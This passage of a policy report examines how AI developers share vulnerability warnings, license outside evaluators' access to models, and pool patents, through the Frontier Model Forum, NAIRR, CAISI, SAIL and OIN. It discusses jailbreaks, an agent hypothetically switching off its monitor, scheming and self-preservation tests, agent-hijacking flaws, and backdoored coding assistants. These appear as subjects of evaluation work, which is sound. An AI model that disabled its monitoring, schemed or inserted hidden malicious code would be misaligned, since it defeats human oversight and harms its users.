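- Vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that weaken a model's safety or security or stop it working as intended. Examples are jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and corrupted training data.
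- Threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share information about who may be responsible and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, describes nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, a member may use another's warning to improve its defences, plan for incidents, design tests or generate training data to correct a known weakness. But training on shared examples makes them less useful for testing. If five companies train their models on the same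 set of jailbreaks, the models will probably resist those jailbreaks, and the set will no longer show how well they resist new ones. Members would do better to reserve some examples for testing only, as MLCommons does with its official prompts.

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Three months later it said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. The companies apparently also use the channel to exchange information about attempts to copy their models, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google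 unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

These reports contain no figures, so an outsider can't tell how many warnings members exchanged, whether one company supplied most of them, or how quickly the others repaired their models. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes it as enabling members to share, so a company could presumably receive warnings without sending any. The details of flaws and attackers stay private for good reason, and the Forum says some tools it plans to distribute are too sensitive to publish. But publishing totals and the typical time between a warning and a repair would help attackers very little. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which runs to the end of July 2026, lists no report on the agreement later than the May paper and Meserole's testimony.

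### Who is outside

The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The 2024 version of its *Membership* required applicants to prove that they could develop or deploy such models at scale and to show a record of safety. A company with thirty employees could accept every rule in the agreement and still not meet these requirements.

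Some large developers are outside too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which is among the Forum's six members. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its grades depend partly on how much a company discloses, so they don't measure how easily someone could attack a model. Even so, the grades suggest that the pool leaves out some of the companies that most need its warnings.

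Governments, universities and evaluators don't belong either, although the Forum's founding mandate covers sharing with governments and other interested parties. Meserole notes that many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government. In February 2026 the Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on that expansion and exploring how to share with governments.

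### A small developer with a known flaw

A hypothetical company sells a homework assistant to schools and runs its own model, adapted from one that anyone can download. A Forum member discovers a way of wording requests that makes its model ignore safeguards, and it tells the other five members. They find the same weakness in their models and fix it within two weeks. The homework assistant has the weakness too, since an attack on one model often works on others, but nobody tells the company.

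The company runs its own copy of the model, so it has to make the repair itself. If it rented the model from a Forum member, the member's repair would probably protect it without any warning. The Forum's published accounts describe no procedure for warning outsiders. The member that discovered the flaw could presumably publish its own finding, as Anthropic has done with several jailbreaks. The other five members may use what they received only for the permitted purposes, none of which clearly covers warning an outside company.

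Suppose attackers who know nothing of the flaw have a 1 per cent chance of finding it on any given day, and the company would take 90 days to find and fix it without help. Attackers would then have about a 60 per cent chance of finding it before it is fixed. If a member warns the company privately on day 14 and the repair takes 30 days, the chance falls to about 36 per cent. If the member publishes the flaw on the first day, attackers have it at once and the company is exposed for the 30 days the repair takes. On these invented figures, a private warning is best for the company. Silence is better than immediate publication only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw on their own.

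One argument for sharing only within a small group is that each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak. If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking dangerous material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 11 per cent with six recipients and about 70 per cent with sixty. Members might also share less with a larger group. Until a flaw is repaired, a description of it can be used to attack the company that reported it, so that company will want to know who reads it. The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust and that companies stop contributing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also thinks that a narrow agreement gets information to the technical teams that can use it without overwhelming them with irrelevant reports. Small outsiders also have less to offer members in return.

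One argument for wider disclosure is that the pupils using the homework assistant have no say in who belongs to the Forum. The circle also gives its members a commercial advantage, because their products become safer than those of companies that had no chance to make the same repair. Wider disclosure would let outside researchers check whether the repairs work, which members are not obliged to allow. Software security offers a compromise in which whoever finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days. This works less well for AI models, because a jailbreak may have no complete repair and a developer can't recall downloaded copies of a model. Publication after 90 days may therefore still help attackers.

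Much of this disagreement concerns the details of the attack, and the company could be warned without them. A neutral host could hold the members' attack examples, run them against the homework assistant and report only that it failed in a certain category. The leak figures are a good reason not to send the examples to sixty companies, but they hardly apply to sending a grade. The host would need the members' permission, which the current list of uses may not provide, and the company would need help fixing the assistant. A small firm that learns it has failed, but not why, is in the same position as a developer with a poor AILuminate grade and has fewer staff to investigate. The Forum plans to distribute safety tools more widely, and a ready-made filter would probably help such a firm more than a grade, despite the risk that attackers would practise against it.

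## Model access as a continuing service

The university group can copy Inspect for free, and a neutral host could keep the group's test questions secret, but the group can't run its tests until it has access to the five developers' models. The developers can't provide that access through a one-time donation, as AISI did with Inspect, because a closed model stays on its developer's machines. Each developer has to keep servers running, maintain accounts, answer users' questions and guard against theft for as long as the test lasts.

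The developer can also change the model or withdraw it, so a group that wants to repeat last year's test, perhaps because somebody disputes the result, may find that the model is no longer available. Keeping an old model available is expensive even when few people use it. Hypothetically, if one copy occupies 16 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, it costs about $420,000 a year. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says the company lets people use certain retired models in special cases, at the normal price.

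Models with published weights are an exception, because the group can keep its own copy. The group then has to find machines to run it on, and still can't examine the filters and monitoring that surround the model in the developer's products.

### What each depth of access reveals

Access can be shallow or deep. The table applies seven depths to the group's test of whether an agent switches off its monitor.

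| Depth of access | What the group could learn | What it still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Whether the agent ever does it in a few attempts by hand | How often it does it |
| Programming interface (API), which lets software send requests | How often the released model does it over thousands of attempts | Whether the model's own behaviour or a filter keeps the number low |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on the group's examples | How easily a customer could train the model to do it | Whether the developer's own training encourages it |
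| Version without safeguards | How often the model tries when nothing stops it | Whether the product's filters would stop it |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model wrote that it wanted to avoid monitoring | Whether that text reflects the real cause |
| Unreleased models and checkpoints | Whether the next model does it, and when in training it began | Which training examples caused it |
| Weights | Which computations inside the model produce it | How the finished product behaves |

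Access to versions without safeguards matters because a filter can make two different models look alike. Suppose one model tries to switch off the monitor in 10 of 100 runs and a filter blocks nine of those attempts, while another model tries in one of 100 runs and has no filter. Through the API, the group sees one success in 100 runs from each model. But if someone finds a way around the filter, the first model will succeed ten times as often as the second.

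Raw reasoning is the unedited text that a model produces while working through a problem. It could help the group tell whether a model closed the monitor to free up memory or to avoid being watched. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

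Most outsiders get much less access. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers and found that many offered fine-tuning through their APIs. Researchers often couldn't get separate access to the filters, or to base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Practice still varied in March 2026, when Anthropic offered fine-tuning only as a preview through Amazon's cloud service and not through its own API.

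Deeper access doesn't always include the shallower forms. A group with the weights but not the filters can't judge the product that customers use, so a licence should list what the tester receives, not just name a level of access. The right depth also depends on what the group hopes to show. If the agent switches off the monitor in the ordinary product, the group can demonstrate this without special access, but if the agent never does so, the group needs deeper access before it can call the model safe.

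### The terms an access licence needs

A licence has to settle at least eleven matters. The middle column gives terms that might suit the group.

| Term | Possible wording | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One named version that stays unchanged | The model changes halfway through, and the results describe two models |
| Depth | Output filters off, raw reasoning included | Developers give different depths, and the comparison fails |
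| Start date | Eight weeks before release | The group reports a fault after the public has started using the model |
| Duration | Six months | Access ends before the group can check a surprising result |
| Usage limits | At least 5,000 attempts | The group makes too few attempts to see rare behaviour |
| Cost | The developer pays for computing power | Only rich institutions can run the test |
| Security duties | Approved staff, secure machines, prompt reports of any breach | One leak persuades developers to end access for everyone |
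| Freedom to publish | The developer has 30 days to request removal of trade secrets, but not of findings | The developer delays or blocks bad news |
| Safe harbour | No lawsuit or account closure for tests within the rules | The group avoids the tests most likely to find faults |
| Suspension | Only for listed reasons, given in writing | The developer can stop a test that is going badly |
| Passing on the right | A second group may repeat the test under the same duties | Nobody can check the results |

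Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers in their study were not open enough about changes to their models, including added filters, which made research hard to reproduce. A developer can solve this by keeping one unchanged version running for testers until the licence ends, while it continues to improve its product.

An access agreement's terms on cost affect the evaluator's independence as well as its budget. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for evaluations, although companies have provided access and tokens (the units of text by which they charge for use). Taking no payment removes one reason to please a developer, but METR still needs the developer's consent for its next evaluation.

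A publication term has to protect trade secrets without letting the developer hide bad results. METR states in its risk report that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, so readers can judge how much the missing material matters. According to thezvi, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI similarly lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

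A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue a researcher, or suspend their account, for testing its model in good faith under stated rules. Both protections matter, because a suspension can ruin a study even if no lawsuit follows. Harrington and Vermeulen found that researchers could lose their accounts when developers enforced their terms, that few developers had adequate appeals processes, and that existing safe harbours might be too weak to stop legal worries from discouraging research.

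This could happen under Anthropic's rules. Recipients of its research credits get no exemption from its usage policy, and its staff act when the share of an organisation's requests breaking the policy passes a threshold. Anthropic also advises research programmes with many members to use one account. If one team in such a programme spends a week trying to provoke harmful answers, all the others could presumably lose access. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption, and Anthropic then labels their account. A safe harbour needs a similar label for researchers without such a contact, because an automated enforcement system can't otherwise distinguish a tester from an attacker.

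Even a good safe harbour can waive only the developer's own rights, so it wouldn't bind a prosecutor, another developer or a cloud company that resells the model under separate terms.

Whether a user can pass on the right of access is especially important for a pool. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), since archived, forbade customers to resell or lease access to their accounts or give outsiders their login details. Under terms like these, an administrator couldn't buy one account and lend it to twenty research groups. The same terms let customers build applications on the model and offer them to others, so the administrator might have built a testing service, but it would have been responsible for everything the groups did with that service.

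### Research credits

OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers credit towards using their models. OpenAI offers up to $1,000, which expires after a year, and reviews applications every three months. Anthropic usually gives $1,000 and reviews applications monthly. Both limit the credit to models that any customer can use and hold recipients to their usage policies. Researchers who think OpenAI has suspended their account by mistake can appeal through its help centre.

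These programmes reduce the cost of shallow access but don't provide deeper access. They also pay for fairly little agent testing. If one attempt at the group's office task costs $10, a $1,000 grant pays for 100 attempts. A model that switches off the monitor once in every 100 attempts on average has about a 37 per cent chance of never doing so in those 100. With 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 per cent.

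Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week. It doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants and reserves the right to reject anyone without explanation. This is understandable in a free programme with so much demand, but a group that hears nothing can't tell whether its proposal was weak or unwelcome. Harrington and Vermeulen warned that developers who control access can favour research that matches their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat.

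### The NAIRR pilot

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) comes closer to a pool. The US National Science Foundation, or NSF, started it as a pilot in 2024, and 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, nonprofits and foundations have since contributed. Researchers apply to the scheme for computing power, data, software or model access. NSF's list of contributions made during the pilot includes:

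- Nvidia: $30 million in support, of which $24 million is computing power.
- Microsoft: $20 million in cloud computing credits, along with access to leading models.
- OpenAI: up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society, and up to $250,000 in model access and accounts for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions.
- Anthropic: access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.
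- Meta: collaboration with researchers who study its Llama models.
- MLCommons: its platform for testing AI systems.

Contributors could evidently restrict how their donations were used. The university group could have applied for OpenAI's credits to run its test, but not for Anthropic's places, which were for climate work. Later terms may be broader. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a February 2026 university guide from UCR Research Computing, lists credits for both companies' models without mentioning climate.

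Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* sets out the application rules. Applicants must be based in the United States and belong to a university, nonprofit, public body, or a startup or small business with a federal grant. Reviewers decide by the end of the month on proposals received by the 15th, and awards last 12 months. Although the application is common to all contributed resources, each resource may have its own eligibility rules and may be removed from the catalogue once projects have claimed all of it.

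According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, recipients must also send short updates after one month and six months, and a three-page final report. Their results must be open and publishable, and they should make all project outputs public as far as possible. This openness suits most science, but the university group would need an exception to keep its questions secret.

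Demand exceeded supply from the first round, when 35 projects received resources although 50 had received positive reviews, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024. One team showed that an attacker could train AI coding assistants to insert malicious code while appearing to work normally. NSF's totals combine every kind of resource, so they don't show how many teams used a company's model to study safety. Still, the NAIRR pilot is good evidence that competing companies will contribute to a scheme with one application process, at least when they give computing power and ordinary products.

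### Two developers test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other somewhat deeper access in the summer of 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic ran its own tests on OpenAI's public models with some of the safeguards outside the models switched off. The tests covered flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal tests on Anthropic's public models, and the companies published their findings on the same day.

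Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, behaved most reliably. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that o4-mini nevertheless resisted jailbreaks, as did o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful requests are related but separate skills, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

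The companies also tested for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue its own aim. Reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates, and the average was below 25 per cent, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. The scenarios were deliberately extreme, so these rates don't predict how often models scheme in ordinary use.

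The exercise showed that rivals can test each other's models and publish unflattering results. But it came too late to influence the release of those models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the findings appeared. An exchange between two companies is also hard to extend to more participants. Five developers would need ten agreements to cover every pair, and a university with no model of its own has no access to offer in return.

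### Agreements with government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, solved part of this problem by making a separate agreement with each developer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their earlier agreements, so CAISI could now test unreleased models from five developers. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with Britain's AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

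Under these agreements, developers often give the centre models with reduced or no safeguards, and it can test them before and after release, including in classified settings. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts how the centre's staff used early access to ChatGPT Agent to study its design, then later attacked the released product. They found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined these with a trick that hijacks the agent could have controlled the computers it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time.

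Outsiders benefit when a developer repairs such flaws, but they may learn little about how the models compare. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, and former officials said the government had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

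NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the agreements as voluntary. The page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so the centre could test it without the developer's permission. The university group has no right to use the centre's access or see its unpublished results.

### One application to five developers

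Suppose the group applies separately to five developers and each approves with a probability of 80 per cent. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all five approve is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

The group can expect four approvals on average and has a 74 per cent chance of getting at least four, so it will probably be able to publish something. But it has only a one-in-three chance of being able to publish the full comparison.

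The decisions probably aren't independent, because the developers are judging the same proposal. Suppose half of all proposals are strong, with a 95 per cent chance of approval at each developer, and half are weak, with a 65 per cent chance. The average is still 80 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen proposal gets all five approvals rises to 44 per cent. A strong proposal has a 77 per cent chance of getting all five, and a weak one has a 12 per cent chance.

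A single application helps only if it limits the developers' freedom to refuse. In the table below, a common reviewer also approves 80 per cent of proposals, and all decisions are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of access to all five models |
|---|---|
| Five separate decisions | 33% |
| Common review, then five unrestricted decisions | 26% |
| Common review, then each developer refuses 5% on listed grounds | 62% |
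| One decision that binds all five | 80% |

A common application form leaves the group worse off if the same five decisions still follow, because it adds a sixth chance of refusal. The NAIRR rule that each resource may have its own eligibility conditions creates this kind of risk.

Common terms could also make better use of limited capacity. Suppose 20 groups apply to five developers, each of which can support four groups. If every developer chooses four at random, a given group has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting all five models. If all the developers support the same four groups, those groups can each compare all five models, and the developers do no extra work. But the other 16 groups get nothing, whereas under separate choices about 13 of the 20 would have had at least one model, so separate choices are better for studies that don't need a comparison.

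A common start date would help too. An applicant who just misses OpenAI's March review must wait until June for a decision, and then up to four weeks for the credit. Anthropic's credit might arrive two months earlier. By the time the applicant can test both companies' models, one company may have released a replacement.

METR's 2026 exercise is the closest real example, because one evaluator took four competing developers through the same process in about a month. It suggests that developers can accept a common request for deep access. But METR had already worked with such companies, so the exercise is weak evidence of how they would treat an unknown university.

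A single application wouldn't create more computing power or staff time, and it couldn't include a developer that refused to join. It would also make a mistaken rejection more serious, because a common reviewer could exclude a group from all five developers. Today, a group that offends one developer can still apply to the other four.

### What worries developers, and what a licence can do about it

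Theft of the weights would be the most damaging failure, since a thief could run the model indefinitely. But few tests require the group to hold a copy. It can send its tasks to the developer's machines, or to a secure host, and receive only the results. Researchers may also be able to study a model's internal computations this way. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University is using NAIRR resources to build a shared service for such work. NIST is working with OpenMined, which took part in the double-blind Gemini test, on evaluations that protect the property of both developers and data owners. None of this entirely prevents copying, because a user can train another model on the answers. A usage limit restricts that, but setting it too low also spoils the test.

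A model without safeguards could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The developer can reduce that danger by removing only the safeguards that would interfere with the test. The university group needs a model that is free to tamper with monitoring software, but that model can still refuse questions about pathogens. The developer will also want to check the logs for misuse, but the logs contain the group's secret questions. A neutral host could keep the logs and show the developer only the requests flagged as possible misuse.

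The workload is a serious problem at the scale Anthropic describes. If a developer received 2,000 applications in a week and spent 15 minutes on each, it would need 500 hours, or more than 12 people working full time. Five developers each reading the same applications would spend 2,500 hours. Shared screening could save 2,000 of those hours, though each developer would still have to support the groups that passed. Shared screening could save more time by giving most groups API access first and reserving unreleased models for those whose early results justify it.

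Developers are also likely to resist any rule that stops them from suspending a testing group's access. If somebody appears to be stealing a model, the developer can't wait a week for a committee to decide. But an unrestricted power to suspend would let a developer cut off a group shortly before it published an embarrassing report. A licence could allow immediate suspension in an emergency, require written reasons within three working days, and give somebody other than the developer the final decision. If the suspension proved unjustified, the group should regain the lost time on the same version of the model. Otherwise a developer could claim an emergency near the end of the licence and let the group's access run out.

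## Patent promises and patent pools in AI

A developer can open its patents to others without running servers or monitoring accounts. OpenAI has opened its patents through a public pledge, while Anthropic, Microsoft and several other companies have done so through a members-only pool.

### What a patent permission gives

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for up to 20 years after the application. Permission to use the patent removes only the risk of being sued by that owner for infringing it. Suppose a developer has patented a safety classifier that reads an AI agent's commands and flags attempts to switch off the software monitoring the agent. A university group wants to use such a classifier to sort thousands of test records. With the owner's permission, the group can build its own version from the published patent.

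A group with permission to use a patented classifier still has to build it. The permission doesn't include the code, weights, training examples, computing power, or the engineers' knowledge of what failed. The law professor Dennis Crouch points out that AI companies tend to treat the details of their models and training as trade secrets. A patent may therefore describe a general method without disclosing the settings that make it work well. Other people may also hold patents on parts of the same classifier, and one owner's permission doesn't cover those patents.

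The law firm Winston & Strawn warns that under US law a model might infringe a patent every time it carries out a patented method, however it learned the method. The Federal Circuit, the American appeals court for patents, has not settled the question. US universities can't count on an exemption for research, because the same court read that exemption very narrowly in a 2002 case against Duke University. In practice, a patent owner has little to gain from suing academics who sell nothing. Evaluators that charge for their tests and companies that build the classifier into a product are more likely targets.

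### OpenAI's pledge, phrase by phrase

OpenAI promises, subject to several conditions, to "only use our patents defensively", but it does not define "defensively". On a narrow reading, OpenAI would use its patents only to countersue someone who had sued it first. A reader of Crouch's post noted that using patents to avoid paying for licences to other people's patents is also defensive. OpenAI might even call it defensive to sue a rival that copied its product. Crouch concludes that the company could enforce its patents aggressively and still claim to be keeping its promise.

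OpenAI's patent promise lapses for anyone who threatens or asserts a claim or starts a proceeding against OpenAI, or helps someone else do so. The wording doesn't limit this to patent claims. Read literally, it means that a newspaper that sued OpenAI over copyright would lose its protection, and a professor who gave evidence for the newspaper might too.

People also lose protection if they "engage in activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB's *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) argues that this could include competing with OpenAI or criticising it, even fairly. A company whose chatbot gave bad answers to customers it shared with OpenAI might also count as harming users. This gives the university group reason to worry, because a report that OpenAI's agent switches off its monitor would hurt OpenAI's reputation. The pledge also has no procedure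 for deciding whether harm has occurred, or for warning people so they can stop.

OpenAI does not call its patent pledge irrevocable or say how long it will last. Crouch contrasts it with IBM's irrevocable 2005 promise not to assert 500 named patents against open-source software. MBHB thinks that OpenAI could change or withdraw the pledge at any time, and that the pledge probably wouldn't bind a company that bought the patents.

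MBHB also thinks the pledge would give no defence in court, because it is an aspiration and not a contract. This seems too confident, because promissory estoppel doesn't depend on a contract. The pledge's vague conditions are a bigger obstacle to a defence. A group that had built a classifier because of the pledge would have to show that its reliance was reasonable, and OpenAI could reply that the group knew about the exception for harm.

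In *Moderna v Pfizer/BioNTech*, the UK High Court became the first court to analyse how to interpret and enforce a patent pledge. The pledge covered COVID-19 vaccine patents and was tied to the pandemic, so the judge could ask what period it covered. The limits of OpenAI's pledge depend on how the other party behaves rather than on a comparable period, which makes it harder for anyone to know in advance whether the pledge protects them. An English decision would not bind an American court in any case.

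One advantage of OpenAI's pledge is that people can use it without paying a fee, signing an agreement or giving patents in return, so a university gets the same promise as Google. The loose conditions also let OpenAI respond to attacks that its lawyers didn't foresee. The broad reading of "harm" is hard to reconcile with the sentence just before the pledge, in which OpenAI supports other people's use and development of AI models. Many of those people are its competitors, so a judge might well refuse to treat ordinary competition as harm. A company that sued safety researchers over a patent would also attract bad publicity.

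These are good reasons to expect that OpenAI won't sue the university group. They would be less reassuring to a company planning to spend millions on a product, which would need to know its legal position if relations with OpenAI soured. OpenAI could have fixed much of this with a few definitions, but the February 2025 version of the pledge has the same wording that MBHB criticised in October 2024. The stakes were small at the time. MBHB found only 11 US patents belonging to OpenAI, while Microsoft had received more than 1,800 in 2023 alone.

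### The Shared AI License Foundation

The Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL, launched on 8 April 2026 with nine companies. Its founders, Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft, sit on its board. eBay and TD Bank Group are board observers, and Block and Figma are ordinary members. Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP* reports that Canon later joined as an observer. Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) reports that Fujitsu had also joined by November, bringing the total to 11 members. Each member pays $25,000 a year, though smaller companies may get a discount.

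Scherer (2026), in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership*, named OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI as notable absentees from SAIL. SAIL's manager told him that the group had not ruled out Chinese companies but didn't want members with a history of disregarding intellectual property.

SAIL advertised 33,000 patent families at its launch (a family is a group of related patents on one invention), and more than 62,000 once Canon had joined. These totals evidently count members' whole portfolios, including patents on products such as cameras, but the licence covers far fewer. Scherer reports an estimate by LexisNexis, a sister company of his publisher, that about 4 per cent of IBM's patents and 3 per cent of Microsoft's would qualify. If 4 per cent of the original 33,000 families qualified, the licence would have covered about 1,300. IBM owned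 about 60 per cent of the qualifying patents and Microsoft 32 per cent. Anthropic owned 0.3 per cent, although 41 per cent of its small portfolio qualified.

According to CMS, the licence is worldwide and royalty-free, so members pay each other nothing wherever they work. It is non-exclusive, so a patent's owner can also license outsiders. Members cannot extend their permission to outsiders or sell it, because the licence is non-sublicensable and non-transferable.

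The licence covers an activity rather than a list of patents. According to Legal 500, members may use one another's patents for foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) and for software made mainly to serve them, including tools for testing and monitoring models, safety mechanisms and oversight. The licence excludes hardware, user interfaces, end-user applications and versions built for one field of work. A member could therefore use another's patented method in a general filter for a chatbot, but perhaps not in a filter designed for a hospital's diagnostic assistant.

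The SAIL agreement covers every patent that a member owns or has the right to license at any time during its membership, including those it acquires after joining, if the patent relates to the covered activity. It also covers later patents that claim the filing date of one of these, even if they issue after the member leaves. A departing member can keep a new invention out of SAIL only by filing it separately, without claiming the earlier date.

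SAIL members can lose their benefits much more easily than they can take back their contributions. According to Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained*, a company that joins in January 2027 and leaves two years later loses its licence to the other members' patents, but they keep their licence to its patents permanently. If the company instead leaves voluntarily after paying for four years, it has passed a three-year threshold and keeps its licence to patents filed before it left. It loses that right if it stops paying, or if a buyer from outside SAIL, other than a financial investor, acquires it and doesn't join within six months.

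Selling a patent doesn't end the licence either, because the buyer takes the patent subject to it. Mondaq attributes this lopsided design to the threat from companies that buy patents in order to sue. If members could withdraw their patents on leaving, they could then sell them to such a company. SAIL doesn't protect against patents that never belonged to a member, and it doesn't pay for anyone's defence.

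A member may sue another, but it risks its licence if it sues over the covered technology, challenges the validity of another member's licensed patent, or materially helps somebody else do either. The patent owner can then give notice, and the member has 30 days to drop the matter or lose its licence. The other members keep their licences to its patents. A validity challenge made in response to an infringement suit is exempt. A member that comes under certain US trade restrictions can lose its licence immediately. The other grounds for ending a membership or suspending a licence are also fixed, so the board can't expel a member just for being unpopular.

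SAIL's stated purpose is to speed up the development of AI, so it is not a safety pool. It licenses better training methods on the same terms as better monitoring methods. Members benefit from being allowed to use each other's patented safety methods, but they don't have to use them. A company could join, use only the training methods, and build a more capable model with no additional safeguards.

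### The Open Invention Network

SAIL's manager told Scherer that SAIL was modeled on the Open Invention Network (OIN), which has protected open-source software from patent suits since 2005. OIN's members license their patents to one another for use in what OIN calls the Linux System, which began with the Linux operating system and now includes 5,181 named pieces of open-source software. OIN reports more than 4,100 members, who together own over three million patents and patent applications.

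| | OpenAI's pledge | SAIL | OIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone who meets the conditions | Members | Members |
| Technology | Anything OpenAI has patented | Foundation models and software that serves them | Listed open-source software |
| Yearly fee | None | $25,000, with some discounts | $0 to $24,000, depending on revenue |
| Must the user own patents? | No | No, but it must license any it has in the field | No, but it must license any it has in the field |
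| If the owner sells a patent | No term | The licence binds the buyer | The licence binds the buyer |
| Help with outsiders' lawsuits | None | None | OIN challenges weak patents |

It is easier to tell what OIN covers than what SAIL covers, because a company can check whether a program is on OIN's list. Legal 500 expects disputes over what "broad" data and a "wide range" of tasks mean in SAIL's definition of a foundation model. However, OIN's list needs regular updates. OIN has usually updated it every 18 to 24 months, and the January 2026 update added more than 650 packages.

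OIN and SAIL also treat takeovers differently. A company that buys more than half of an OIN member generally comes under the licence itself, so the network can grow when members change hands. When a SAIL member is taken over, SAIL shrinks unless the buyer chooses to join.

OIN also helps to challenge patents, which SAIL leaves to its members. In 2021 a programme that OIN founded and helped to fund challenged a patent on moving virtual machines between computers. The patent's owner had asserted it against several cloud companies. The US patent office held all the challenged claims unpatentable in January 2023. OIN puts the programme's success rate at about 90 per cent.

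For two decades, a small group of funders, including IBM, Google and Toyota, paid for the Open Invention Network (OIN), and everyone else joined free. *OIN 2.0* (Open Invention Network, 2026), announced in January 2026, introduced fees for organisations with revenue of at least $10 million. Existing members keep free protection for the software on OIN's older lists. SAIL has charged from the start, which may put off the kind of small organisations that helped OIN grow.

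OIN may prove more useful than SAIL for open safety tools. It expects to add AI software to its list and accepts nominations from open-source projects, so the maintainers of a testing framework could propose their own. If OIN added the framework, members could use it without fear of other members' patents. A classifier never released as open source would not qualify.

### A university and a patented classifier

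The university group's position depends on who owns the patent on the classifier that detects agents switching off their monitor. If OpenAI owns it, the group can build a version today and rely on the pledge. But it may lose that protection if another part of the university sues OpenAI, and it can't be sure it is allowed to publish an embarrassing result. If the owner has released the classifier under Apache 2.0, the group gets the software and a patent licence, and needs no pledge.

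If a SAIL member owns the patent, the group has no permission to use it. Anthropic couldn't sublicense it to the group, because its own licence doesn't allow that. Patent attorneys at Marks & Clerk compare SAIL with mobile telecoms, where companies that own patents essential to a standard often have to license outsiders on fair and reasonable terms. SAIL isn't based on a standard and creates no such duty. Its members can still license anyone they choose, so the group can ask the owner for a licence, as it could before SAIL existed.

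The university could instead join, even if it owned no patents. But the $25,000 annual fee is a lot for one experiment, and the university would have to stay for three years to keep any permission after leaving, for a total of $75,000. It would also have to permanently license any patents it owned in the field, including those for inventions by colleagues who had nothing to do with the test. A university that earns money from AI patents would probably refuse.

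The group might also pay a SAIL member to run the classifier, but the member's licence doesn't extend to its customers. In the US, an authorised sale can end the patent owner's rights in the thing sold, but Legal 500 cautions against assuming that this applies to a model that customers use over the internet. The group would also have to send its test records, including secret questions, to a company whose model it may be testing.

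Of these routes, only the Apache release gives the group the classifier itself. A SAIL member also gets only the patent licence, because companies that join don't hand over models, weights, training data or trade secrets.

### Clauses for a safety patent pledge

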